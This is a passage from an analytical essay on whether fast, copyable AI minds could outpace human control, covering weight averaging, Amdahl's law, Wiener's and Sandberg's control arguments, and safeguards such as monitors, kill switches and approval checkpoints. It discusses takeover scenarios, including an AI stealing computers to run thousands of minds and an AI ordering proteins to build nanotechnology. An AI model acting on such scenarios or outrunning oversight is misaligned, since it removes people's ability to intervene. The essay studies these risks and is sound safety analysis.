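The stolen computers would together perform about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, enough for 12,000 minds. That number depends almost entirely on the assumption that each mind needs only 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. Sotala also gives Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 range for a full emulation of a human brain. At its lower end, 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, the same computers could not run even one mind. Even at 10<sup>13</sup>, each mind would be spread over about 29 home computers, which would have to exchange results over household internet connections at every step, so the 12,000 copies would probably think slowly.

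People in large groups often fail to work toward a common goal. Sotala draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who showed in 1965 that each member of a large group is tempted to let the others do the work, because one person's contribution hardly changes the result. Bostrom thinks that a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid such problems. Sotala suggests something similar about minds without self-interest, which would lose little if one were deleted while others survived.

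However, identical programs do not necessarily share a goal. Two copies of one language model can bargain against each other if one works for a buyer and the other for a seller. Even the same instruction can put copies in conflict, for example if each is told to make as much money as possible for its own client. Bostrom's definition of a clan includes a common goal, so a group of copies is not necessarily a clan.

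Sotala discusses an objection by Bach, who argued in 2010 that companies, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual. On this view, AI would strengthen organisations without changing their basic nature. Sotala answers that an organisation can do more at once by adding people, but it cannot make them think faster or give them new mental abilities. It also becomes less efficient as it grows, and small groups inside it can divert it from its purpose.

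His full list of advantages has four groups, and he is careful to attach conditions to them:

| Group | Advantages | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Faster serial thought; more parallel power and memory | Continued progress in hardware |
| Self-improvement | Better algorithms; new mental modules; motivation that can be adjusted | Minds that are easy to understand and modify |
| Co-operation | Copying; perfect co-operation; better communication; transfer of skills | Enough hardware for the copies, and modifiable minds for most of the rest |
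| Freedom from human handicaps | Fewer biases and faulty rules of thumb | Minds that are easy to understand and modify |

Modern language models only partly meet the condition about modification. Engineers can change them by further training, but they understand little of how the weights produce a given answer, so they cannot simply find a model's skill at chemistry and improve it. Trained networks also pick up many human biases from their training text, so they do not automatically have the last group of advantages either.

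### How identical copies pool what they learn

Bostrom writes that copies of a program could share knowledge as well as goals. A billion copies could synchronise their databases so that each had everything any of them had learned in the previous hour. He adds that the copies would have to store their knowledge in a standard format, so some machines, including early emulations of human brains, could not exchange thoughts this way.

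Hinton's weight averaging satisfies this condition, and AI companies already use versions of it in training. He contrasts digital computers with brains. A brain stores knowledge in connections that suit its own particular neurons, so the knowledge is lost when the brain dies. Hinton calls this mortal computation. It can use very little power, but people can pass on what they know only by teaching, and learners have to imitate what their teachers say and do. Digital computation needs more energy and precisely made chips, but any suitable machine can run the same weights. In a 2025 lecture, summarised on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, he calls digital minds immortal because a stored copy of the weights survives the destruction of the hardware.

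Because all the copies have the same weights in the same places, they can learn together:

1. *N* copies start with identical weights.
2. Each copy studies different data and computes how its weights should change. For copy *i*, call this change Δ*w*<sub>i</sub>.
3. The copies exchange these changes and work out the average: Δ*w* = (1/*N*) Σ Δ*w*<sub>i</sub>.
4. Every copy applies the average, so all of them are identical again.

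Suppose one weight is 0.50, and three copies compute changes of +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04. The average is +0.02, so the weight becomes 0.52 in all three. A large model does this for every weight at once.

When each copy computes a single small training step, the average of their changes is exactly the change one copy would have computed from all the data together. A thousand copies can read a thousand batches of text in the time one copy needs for one, and every copy benefits from all of them.

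A thousand copies of a model that average what they learn do not learn a thousand times as fast as one. A change computed from a small batch points only roughly in the right direction, and averaging *N* such changes reduces the random error by a factor of √*N*. Averaging across a hundred copies therefore makes the direction about ten times more precise, but the model still takes just one step, and a hundred steps in sequence would usually take it much further. Training has a serial part that extra copies cannot shorten, and each additional copy helps less once the direction is precise.

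### A trillion bits and a sentence

In a talk quoted in the notes entitled *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton says that copies exchange trillions of bits in each round of averaging, whereas a person conveys at most a few hundred in a sentence.

A trillion weights at 16 bits each make 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, which a link carrying 100 gigabits a second can send in 160 seconds. Averaging takes about twice that, or five minutes and 20 seconds, because in an efficient scheme each copy sends and receives roughly two full sets of numbers, however many copies take part. A 20-word sentence has about 100 bits by Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, so one set of weight changes has as many bits as 160 billion such sentences. At 13 bits per second, the lower of the two estimates for speech, a person would have to talk for about 39,000 years to convey that many bits.

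But a weight change takes up far more bits than the knowledge it carries. Suppose a copy has just read a million tokens of new text, at about four bits of information each. It cannot have learned more than four million bits from them, yet its weight change takes up 16 trillion. Nearly all of those bits describe how to adjust this particular network and would be useless to anything else. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, John Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. An entire trillion-weight model could then hold 3.6 trillion bits, less than a quarter of the size of the update.

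Hinton's talk implies that digital models communicate hundreds of billions of times faster than people, but the University of Bristol summary says only that they are "millions of times more efficient" at sharing information. Neither number measures how much more a copy knows after the exchange.

Averaging weight changes mainly saves study time. Sending the million tokens themselves would take far fewer bits than sending the weight changes, but each copy would then have to learn from them separately. With averaging, a thousand copies can each study a thousandth of the material and share what they learn. Human colleagues who divide up a library can only tell one another about the books they have read, which does not give the listeners the readers' full understanding.

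This division of labour helps to explain why chatbots know so much. Digital Scholarship quotes Hinton telling the journalist Scott Pelley that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in a brain, yet know far more than a person does. Hinton infers that they probably have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections. The amount of text they are trained on is also part of the explanation. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day over 80 years would read 3.5 billion words, so the training text equals the lifetime reading of about 3,200 such people.

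Hinton claims that chatbots have learned thousands of times more than any one person, but they needed a huge amount of text to do so, and people learn to speak and reason from a tiny fraction of it. A brain may learn better when examples are scarce, as in a new field or an unusual emergency. Copying a machine helps least in those cases because the copies have little different material to study.

### Why the copies must match

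Averaging the weights of networks that learned separately fails, even if they are equally good at the same task. For example, two small networks might both recognise cats and dogs. In one, the first unit responds to cats and the second to dogs, while in the other the order is reversed. If an engineer averages their weights, both units respond weakly to both animals, and the new network is worse than either of the old ones. Large models contain far more units, so they can be mismatched in far more ways.

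Different models can still learn from each other's outputs. One model writes answers and the other trains to reproduce them, which is close to how Hinton describes teaching between brains. The first model can produce millions of examples, but the second may still miss much of what the first has learned. The very large numbers in Hinton's comparison therefore apply between identical copies of a model, not between rival companies' models.

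For years the copies also had to be close together, because ordinary training averages their changes after every step. For a trillion-weight model, exchanging those changes over 100-gigabit links would take five minutes and 20 seconds per step, making training impractical. In *DiLoCo*, Arthur Douillard and colleagues (2023) let each group of processors train on its own for about 500 steps before averaging the accumulated changes. Eight groups produced a small language model as good as one from ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data. Spread over 500 steps, the trillion-weight model's communication time would add only 0.64 seconds to each step.

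*Streaming DiLoCo* (2025), by many of the same researchers, reduced the network load again. The copies exchange one part of the model at a time while they continue training, and send four bits per weight instead of 16 or more. By then the company Prime Intellect had used a related method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines across three continents. Its successor, INTELLECT-2, was released in May 2025 and has 32 billion weights. To train it, scattered machines instead attempted problems and sent their attempts to a central group, which trained on them and sent back new weights. This work makes Hinton's method less dependent on a single building. But the published models were much smaller than the largest commercial ones, so they do not show that the savings hold at a trillion weights.

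### Learning on the job

Bostrom's hourly exchange would require copies to pool what they learn while working, which is different from pooling experience during training. The weights of most models stay fixed after release, so when one copy spends a morning learning how a company's accounts are organised, the other copies do not gain that knowledge.

Companies have technical reasons for keeping the weights fixed. Training on new material can overwrite old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A model that changed every hour would also need constant retesting, and one customer's secrets could end up in weights used to serve another. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), told a conference in September 2025 that AI will need continual learning to get the full power of experience, "which we don't yet have" (Shanghai Municipal Government,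 *AI is entering its 'era of experience'*, 2025).

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model read a passage, write its own study notes and train on them. It then answered questions without seeing the passage again, with 47 per cent accuracy, compared with about 33 per cent when it trained on the passage alone. But the old difficulty remained, and its performance on earlier passages declined as it went on to new ones.

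One commercial product, the programming tool Cursor, has come closer to Bostrom's picture. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The company records which suggestions users accept, trains the model on the results and releases an update, in a cycle of about two hours. Experience from many copies therefore reaches all of them within hours. The task suits this method unusually well because the model makes a very large number of small suggestions and learns almost at once whether each was accepted. An agent that drafts contracts may not learn for months that a clause was a mistake, and often it is never told.

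Sotala's idea of skills as separate modules also has a working counterpart. In *LoRA* (2021), Edward Hu and colleagues kept a model's main weights fixed and trained a small set of additional weights for each new task. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this reduced the file for a new skill from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can send the smaller file in about three milliseconds. Any copy of the same base model can load it, but a different model cannot use it, and someone still has to collect the examples and train the added weights.

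For most other work, copies use written notes to pass on what they have learned. A copy that spent the morning on a company's accounts can leave a thousand-word note, which the next copy reads in seconds. But every later copy has to read the note again at the start of each task, because reading does not change the model's weights.

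## The view that the outside world sets the pace

Kevin Kelly, founding executive editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, rejects Bostrom's claim that brain power is the main limit on how fast civilisation develops, an idea he calls "thinkism". He argues that most of the time between a question and its answer is spent on experiments, construction and failure, which take as long for a fast thinker as for a slow one. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a finished invention changes little until people and organisations learn to use it.

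### Thoughts without results

In *Thinkism*, on his blog The Technium, Kelly quotes a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI system takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours. A few hours later it has worked out how to design artificial proteins, and it emails orders to online laboratories. Two days later the proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly says "not much" would really happen on the day after such a system appeared.

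Kelly objects that the system would lack the data. Nobody can discover how a cell ages by reading every published paper, because the papers do not contain the answer. Someone has to run experiments, and living things take days, months or years to produce a result. He adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. The history of the Higgs boson supports him. Theorists predicted the particle in 1964, but nobody knew whether it existed until 2012, after physicists and engineers had built a 27-kilometre accelerator. A faster mind could have shortened the design work, but not the time spent digging the tunnel or waiting for government funding.

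Kelly (2017) argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that computer simulations do not avoid the wait, because a simulation runs faster than the thing it models only by leaving something out. Researchers then have to check the model against the real thing, at the real thing's pace. He expects that a model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body does.

A model can leave out details and still be accurate. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead with models that ignore almost everything about a planet except its mass and motion. Cells are harder to model because biologists do not know in advance which details they can leave out, and they need experiments to find out.

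Kelly argues that AI systems designing better AI systems would also need data, experiments, and trial and error. The argument is weaker here because most experiments in AI research run on computers, so more or faster chips can shorten them, whereas nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism in the same way. His separate claim that AI performance was not growing exponentially is out of date, but the argument about experiments does not depend on it. Kelly expects AI to speed up science significantly and rejects only the idea of instant discoveries.

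### Products, firms and laws

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide technical progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of that use, which may require new laws or a different kind of company. They argue that each stage has its own speed limits and expect the largest economic effects of AI to take decades.

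This view's best example of a limit on innovation compares two systems that learned from experience. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions and so collect better data, but this took more than two decades. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without harming anyone, whereas a car's mistake could kill someone. Developers therefore had to expand their road tests cautiously, and faster computers would not have made mistakes on the road less dangerous.

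Many ordinary jobs present a milder version of this problem. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is unwritten, so an AI system can learn it only by working there. What it learns may not apply at another organisation, and privacy rules may stop anyone from sharing it. Narayanan told a World Bank conference that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. If so, how fast AI systems learn depends partly on how quickly people let them into their work.

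People have good reasons to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are serious. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do because they suspect sepsis. Running the tool faster would not have corrected this flaw.

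A technology can spread slowly even when it works well. The economist Paul David found that electricity had little effect on measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who switched to electricity gained little until they had rearranged their buildings around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and managing workers differently.

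The internet removes one source of delay, since a company can offer a new AI model to hundreds of millions of people the day it is ready. But *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* distinguishes offering a product from getting people to use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These figures describe chatbot use before AI agents were widely used.

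Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that competition can absorb the gains. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit draft documents ten times faster, the court may receive more documents and decide the case no sooner.

They conclude that an AI system could not remove these limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside the system. However, they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

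The historical comparison is imperfect because factory owners had to learn how to use electric motors, whereas customers of an AI system that could do a whole job would have less to learn. A new company could also organise itself around such systems from the start, without waiting for older firms to change. It would still depend on customers, suppliers and the officials who issue permits, some of whom would continue to work at human speed.

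### Light, sensors and motors

The limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe come from human choices, so people could relax them. Sandberg describes limits that come from physics. He expects computers to become many orders of magnitude faster, but he doesn't expect the same of the signals between them or the machines they control.

Sending a question through optical fibre to a computer 10,000 kilometres away and receiving the reply takes about 95 milliseconds. A person would barely notice the delay, but to a mind running 10,000 times faster, it would feel like about 16 minutes, which is within the range of round-trip signal delays between Earth and Mars.

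There is therefore a trade-off between speed and connection. The faster a mind gets, the slower distant events and its own internal signals seem to it. Bostrom's mind the size of a dwarf planet worked as a unit because its parts could exchange signals within 10 milliseconds. For a mind 10,000 times faster, the equivalent delay is one microsecond, and light covers only 150 metres each way in that time. Such a mind would have to fit inside a large building or let its distant parts fall out of sync.

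But the delay does little to help people keep up. People take more than 200 milliseconds to react to a flash of light, over twice as long as the signal's round trip. Suppose a task needs 1,000 requests to the distant computer, each depending on the last reply, and a person spends ten seconds on each. The person needs 2 hours and 47 minutes. The fast mind, which thinks 10,000 times faster, needs one second for thinking and 95 seconds for the signals. The delay reduces its advantage, but it still finishes in about a hundredth of the person's time.

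An AI can get information even faster if it sends many requests at once or keeps copies of useful data nearby. Copies work for an encyclopedia, which changes slowly, but not for a share price or the answer to a question that nobody has asked before.

Sandberg points out a different problem with fast sensors, which is that the more often they take a reading, the less light or sound they collect for each one. A camera might receive 10,000 photons a second from a dim object. At 100 pictures a second, each picture records about 100 photons, with a random variation of about 10. At 10,000 pictures a second, each records one photon on average, and more than a third record none. The camera takes a hundred times as many pictures but gathers no more information about the object. A mind that acts on the first few pictures decides sooner but is more likely to be wrong.

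Machines that move things are slower still, and larger ones generally take longer to respond. If a robot arm needs half a second to reach a cup, a mind running 10,000 times faster than a person's would experience an 83-minute wait. Sandberg concludes that fast computation helps small systems with strong, clear signals more than large ones with weak, uncertain signals. He adds that the slowest participant sets the speed of any interaction, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mainly with each other rather than with people.

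### Amdahl's law for a whole project

Sotala's formula for Amdahl's law also works for a project in which only the thinking gets faster. If *p* is the thinking's share of the project's time and *s* is the factor by which it speeds up, the overall speed-up is

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

In a ten-year project with eight years of thinking and two years of experiments, *p* is 0.8. If the thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, it takes about three days. The experiments still take two years, so the whole project takes about a fifth as long. Making the thinking a million times faster would save less than three more days. If the project were half thinking and half experiments, speeding up the thinking 1,000 times would make the whole project only about twice as fast.

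| Share of time sped up (*p*) | Speed-up if *s* = 10 | Speed-up if *s* = 1,000 | Upper limit, however large *s* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

Faster processors raise *s*, as do extra copies when the thinking can be divided among them, but neither changes *p*. If *p* is 80 per cent, making thinking 1,000 times faster gives nearly all the possible benefit, so it hardly matters whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right about a factor of 10,000. It matters a great deal if *p* is 99.9 per cent.

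Kelly in effect argues that *p* is well below 100 per cent in most of science, but he gives no figure. The share is also hard to measure from outside. A scientist who spends two years on experiments may spend much of that time deciding what to do next. Some of the thinking may also happen while an experiment is running, and speeding up that thinking would save no time.

### How a fast mind could shrink the slow part

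The formula assumes that the fast mind carries out the same project as the slow one. Defenders of the speed argument can reply that the fast mind would choose a plan with less waiting, which would raise *p*.

Careful planning can save a lot of time. Suppose one gene out of 1,000 causes a disease, and a month-long experiment can show without error whether any group of genes includes it. A researcher who tests the genes one at a time will need about 500 months on average. A researcher who tests half the remaining genes each time will need ten months.

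An even better plan takes one month. The researcher numbers the genes in binary, which needs ten digits, and runs ten experiments at once. The first tests every gene whose number has 1 as its first digit, the second tests every gene whose number has 1 as its second digit, and so on. Together, the ten results give the binary number of the gene.

This example shows that thinking can sometimes replace waiting, but it is far tidier than most research. Real experiments give unclear results, and many diseases involve several genes that affect one another. Human scientists already know these methods, so a fast mind would gain only from plans they have missed or have not had time to work out.

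Running experiments in parallel raises *p* only if they do not depend on each other's results, and it requires more laboratories, materials and volunteers. A network connection would help a system order experiments from many laboratories at once, but it would not shorten any single experiment, such as a trial that follows patients for five years.

Simulation replaces some of the waiting with computing, so it raises *p* to the extent that people can trust the model. Chess is the extreme case because its rules describe everything that matters.

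Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, extended this reply to ordinary jobs in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a debate with Narayanan. She suggested that AI companies hope to train systems on games, code and other simulated tasks until they need very little experience of real tasks. After ten million practice runs on video games, a system might need only 10,000 examples of a lawyer's work instead of ten million. If law firms could supply 1,000 examples a day, collecting them would take ten days instead of 27 years. Narayanan agreed that such a success would be strong evidence against his speed limit, but he doubted it would happen because he thinks much of the learning has to take place in real organisations.

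A fast mind might also redesign the slow step. Cancer researchers, for example, sometimes measure whether a drug shrinks tumours, which takes months, instead of whether patients live longer, which takes years. This can raise *p* a great deal. But someone first has to run long trials to show that shrinking tumours predicts longer life, and regulators have to accept the evidence. Many other shortcuts may also be quick to design but still need the agreement of the people who bear the risk.

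The remaining reply is that a system could avoid slow projects and work only where nearly everything is digital, without trying to change *p*. In *AI Acceleration Has Natural Speed Bumps*, Dasey accepts that people who expect a rapid takeoff are probably right about mathematics and computer science. An AI system can propose a theorem, and a proof-checking program can test it almost at once. He contrasts this with clinical trials, which go no faster than the disease develops and patients enrol. Some digital work also involves hidden delays. Sandberg notes that when a program depends on its users or surroundings, its faults may appear only after long use, however fast the program runs.

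Digital fields make up a small part of the economy, but Cotra argues against judging by the economy-wide average. Although replacing every job would depend on the slowest adopters, such as hospitals and courts, a catastrophe would need only one field in which AI could act quickly, and criminals do not wait for regulators' approval. She also worries that companies will use AI mainly to speed up AI research, leaving the outside world little warning before very capable systems appear.

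Narayanan replied that harmful projects have slow steps too, and that governments can defend those steps. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus, for instance, has to obtain the materials, so suppliers can screen orders and check who their customers are. This answer works for weapons that people must physically make, but less well for attacks carried out entirely on computers, which have few physical steps that anyone could block.

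## The view that speed alone can defeat human control

Narayanan's plan to defend the slow steps of a harmful project works only if somebody has time to block them. Wiener warned in 1960 that people may not have that time. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, similarly told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that AI might move so fast that people could no longer follow events or intervene when needed (indy100's *Sam Altman warns about the potential dangers of AI*).

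### Wiener's argument

Wiener disputed the common belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put in, and that they can therefore always step in and change what it does. His counterexample was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). It adjusted its strategy by studying past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training it could beat the person who had programmed it, though it still played the endgame clumsily.

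His argument has five steps:

1. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act far faster and more precisely than people, so they can outdo people without being more intelligent.
2. People may understand what such a machine does eventually, but only long after it has finished.
3. Their criticism may then come too late to affect the result.
4. If the machine's action is also irrevocable, they cannot repair the result afterwards.
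5. Their last chance to control the machine is therefore before they start it. They must make sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

One reply to the third step is that people can switch off a machine they do not understand. Wiener answers that they may not know when to do it. He compares them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand because he cannot feel the position of his limbs, even though his muscles work. In another example, a factory has instructions to make as many bottles as possible, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This can happen even if the factory is slow by a computer's standards, as long as it makes bottles faster than news about sales reaches the owner.

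The fifth step is hard to satisfy because people often describe their purposes badly. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", which Wiener retells, a man wishes for 200 pounds and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener feared something similar from a machine that learned to fight by playing war games. If the scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points. Its makers could not train it on real wars instead, because fighting enough of them for the machine to learn would probably wipe out humanity.

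Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied in the journal *Science* four months later. In a passage quoted by Today in Science History, he says that a machine has no will and its apparent intentions either belong to its programmer or follow from the programmer's rules. This is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to rebel, but it does not affect the argument about speed, because the bottle factory has no will either and does exactly what its owner asked. Language models also fit Samuel's description less well than the programs of 1960 did, because they learn most of their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

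### Two gaps and three ways to lose control

Sandberg pairs his cybernetic gap, in which a process moves too fast for its controller, with an "ethical gap", in which computing moves faster than the human discussion that should set its goals. Suppose a shop's program changes prices every second, and a storm leaves the town short of drinking water. A second program could close the cybernetic gap by holding every price below a ceiling. But people would still have to decide what price is fair in an emergency, and the shop might sell out before they agreed.

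Sandberg describes three ways in which people can lose control of a fast system:

- **The controller cannot keep up.** It learns what the system is doing too late, or takes too long to work out a response.
- **The parts interact badly.** Each part does its own job well, but together they produce something nobody wanted.
- **The parts fall out of step.** They can no longer coordinate when they need to act together.

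Two pricing programs can interact badly even when each one's rule makes some sense alone. If one always sets its price for a book 1 per cent below its rival's and the other always sets its price 27 per cent above, the price rises by about 26 per cent a round, and a 30-dollar book costs about 2,900 dollars after 20 rounds. Somebody has nearly three weeks to notice if the programs update once a day, but only 20 seconds if they update once a second.

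Sandberg compares the third case to an empire whose army takes longer to reach a rebellious province than the rebels need to dig in. Emperors could solve this by giving local governors the power to act at once. A company that uses fast AI systems has the same reason to let them act without asking headquarters, which leaves headquarters with less control.

### Why competitors keep getting faster

Competition may discourage owners from slowing a system down, even if its speed makes it harder to control. Sandberg explains that in a market where the fastest competitor takes most of the gains, each firm has a reason to go faster than would otherwise be worthwhile, because slower firms may not survive.

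Suppose two firms share a market worth 100 million dollars a year, and each must decide whether to keep a human check on its AI system. Dropping the check makes a firm faster but causes accidents that cost it 10 million. Equally fast firms take 50 million each, while a faster firm takes 80 million and leaves 20 million to its rival. If the rival keeps its check, a firm earns 70 million by dropping its own and 50 million by keeping it. If the rival drops its check, the firm earns 40 million by dropping its own and 20 million by keeping it. Both therefore drop the check and earn 40 million each, although each would have earned 50 million if both had kept it. Society loses even more if some of the accidents hurt other people.

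Sandberg cites a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman that applies similar reasoning to teams racing to build powerful AI. In the model, when safety work slows a team, the race tends to produce unsafe AI, and the danger grows if teams can see one another's progress.

Recent evidence suggests that removing human steps can make AI work much faster. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes a report by the AI company Anthropic that sessions with its Claude models spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. By Amdahl's law, a session that never had to wait would finish five times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, add that each human step a company removes makes keeping the remaining ones a greater disadvantage.

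Governments can counter this competitive pressure by imposing the same delay on every firm, so that no one loses by waiting. Sandberg thinks they could do this in particular areas, such as stock markets, but considers it unlikely that anyone could slow computing as a whole.

### The time left to intervene

People can prevent a harm only if they finish responding before it becomes irreversible:

*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>act</sub> < *t*<sub>harm</sub>

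The left side is the intervention time, and *t*<sub>harm</sub> is the time from the start of the problem until nobody can undo the damage. Sandberg describes a similar condition for organisations, which are unlikely to deal with a challenge that develops faster than their leaders can notice, understand and react to it.

His example of nuclear missiles shows how much depends on the right side. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington and about five between Islamabad and Delhi. If one is launched by accident, the target country's leaders may want to retaliate before it lands, so the country that launched it has to persuade them in time that it was a mistake. If the two governments need four minutes to confirm the launch and three to get a call through, Moscow and Washington have 23 minutes left to decide what to do. Islamabad and Delhi have no time left, and would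 have only two minutes even if computers confirmed the launch instantly.

Leaders in Delhi and Islamabad have less time to respond to a missile launch than those in Washington and Moscow only because they are closer together. They are no less intelligent, and their missiles are no more sophisticated. This supports Wiener's claim that people can lose control of events without facing a superior intelligence.

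Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report how long they take to deal with harmful behaviour by AI agents. Their measure adds up the time from the agent's action to an automatic warning, from the warning to a human review, and from the review to a remedy. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, the total was nearly three hours. The agent can continue to do damage throughout that time.

The condition is also harder to meet when many problems arrive at once. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that sets off 5,000 warnings at a company whose staff review about 50 cases a week. At that rate, reviewing them all would take almost two years. The staff could work faster in an emergency, but it is unclear whether they could do so fast enough.

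Having enough time does not guarantee control. A reviewer also needs usable evidence, the authority to intervene and some way to change the outcome (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026).

### Airbags and other fast automation

People already trust some machines that act too fast for anyone to intervene. Drivers would not want an airbag to wait for their approval, for example. Sandberg notes that its control unit decides whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, long before a person could react.

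Airbags are acceptable because engineers make the important decisions beforehand. The unit's only task is to detect a serious crash and inflate the bag, and its makers can test it by crashing cars. American airbags of the 1990s still killed some children and small adults in minor crashes, and regulators then added tests for smaller people. Narrow automation can fail in conditions that engineers didn't test, but they can usually find and correct the fault.

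An agent with an open-ended task is much harder to test. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that nobody can list all the sequences of actions such an agent might take, because its makers designed it to work without step-by-step instructions. If an agent chose among only ten actions at each of 20 steps, it would have 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences. A tester who tried a million of them every second would need more than three million years to try them all.

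Testers can try a sample instead, but they can easily miss rare failures. If an agent does something disastrous in one task out of a million, testers who try 10,000 tasks have a 99 per cent chance of missing it. Customers who gave the agent a million tasks a day would see about one disaster a day.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people have to judge an agent's actions while it works. But they also say that agents produce material faster than people can properly review it, which is the same problem Wiener raised.

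The comparison with airbags still holds to the extent that a company can narrow an agent's job. An agent that may read invoices but not pay them cannot empty a bank account, whatever sequence of actions it chooses. But narrowing the job makes the agent less useful, since customers pay for open-ended agents partly for their ability to do things nobody planned.

### Faster control

Speed can also improve control. A steam engine's governor, which adjusts the flow of steam as the engine's speed changes, keeps the engine steady because it responds quickly. Sandberg explains that slow controllers tend to oversteer because they act on old information.

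Suppose a boat is 10 degrees off course, and once a minute the helmsman turns it by the full error shown on his instrument. If the reading is current, one turn puts the boat back on course. If the reading is a minute old, he corrects the error, still sees it on the instrument and corrects it again. The boat then swings 10 degrees to either side indefinitely. If the reading is two minutes old, the swings keep getting larger. A faster instrument would solve the problem even if the helmsman were no more skilled.

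Fast AI systems could be used to supervise other fast AI systems. A monitor that reads everything an agent does could notice trouble in seconds, when a person might need hours. But no single measurement shows whether an agent is doing what its owner wants, whereas a helmsman knows the right course and can measure any deviation from it. A monitor can keep up with the agent and still enforce the wrong goal. It may also share the agent's blind spots, as Pistillo and colleagues warn, especially if both run on similar models.

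Faster automatic control may leave people less able to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called this an irony of automation in 1983. As a system handles more of the work, its operators lose practice and know less about what is happening, so they are least prepared when they have to intervene. In the condition above, a better monitor reduces *t*<sub>notice</sub> but may increase *t*<sub>decide</sub>.

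### Plans made in advance

People can save time in an emergency by deciding beforehand what to do. Sandberg calls such prepared responses "cached" actions. He thinks they could help if AI improved too quickly for people to deliberate carefully but slowly enough for them to respond. His paper describes Japan's earthquake warning system, which detects the first signs of an earthquake and stops trains before the damaging wave reaches them. Nobody has to make a decision during the emergency, so *t*<sub>decide</sub> is almost zero.

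The Japanese system works because engineers know how an earthquake registers on a sensor, and because stopping a train unnecessarily does little harm. But an agent's owner may not know what to look for. Sandberg notes that stock exchange circuit-breakers, which halt trading, catch only the events their designers described and may give a false sense of security about everything else. A rule can cause false alarms if it is too broad or miss real trouble if it is too narrow.

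Stopping an agent may also fail to stop its effects. In an example from Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*, switching off an agent does not cancel a payment it has already instructed another system to make. The article reports advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to cut an agent's network access and its link to the computers that run its model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also expresses doubt that emergency switches and rollbacks, which restore a system to an earlier state, will work in novel situations or after irreversible actions.

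A safer plan is to make the agent wait before it does anything irreversible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people cannot approve every action in a long task. It recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible each action is. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says the agent could meanwhile continue any work that does not depend on the human's decision.

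While the agent waits for approval, the harm cannot happen, so the reviewer can take as long as necessary. But the owner has to recognise in advance which actions are dangerous, and several harmless-looking actions may be dangerous together. Reviewers who face repeated requests can also stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". A firm that makes its agents wait may also lose business to one that does not.

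### Decisions need information

Even a perfectly fast controller has to wait for evidence. Sandberg argues that nobody can soundly act on an event before being certain enough that it has happened. The maximum speed of a decision therefore depends on how much uncertainty is acceptable.

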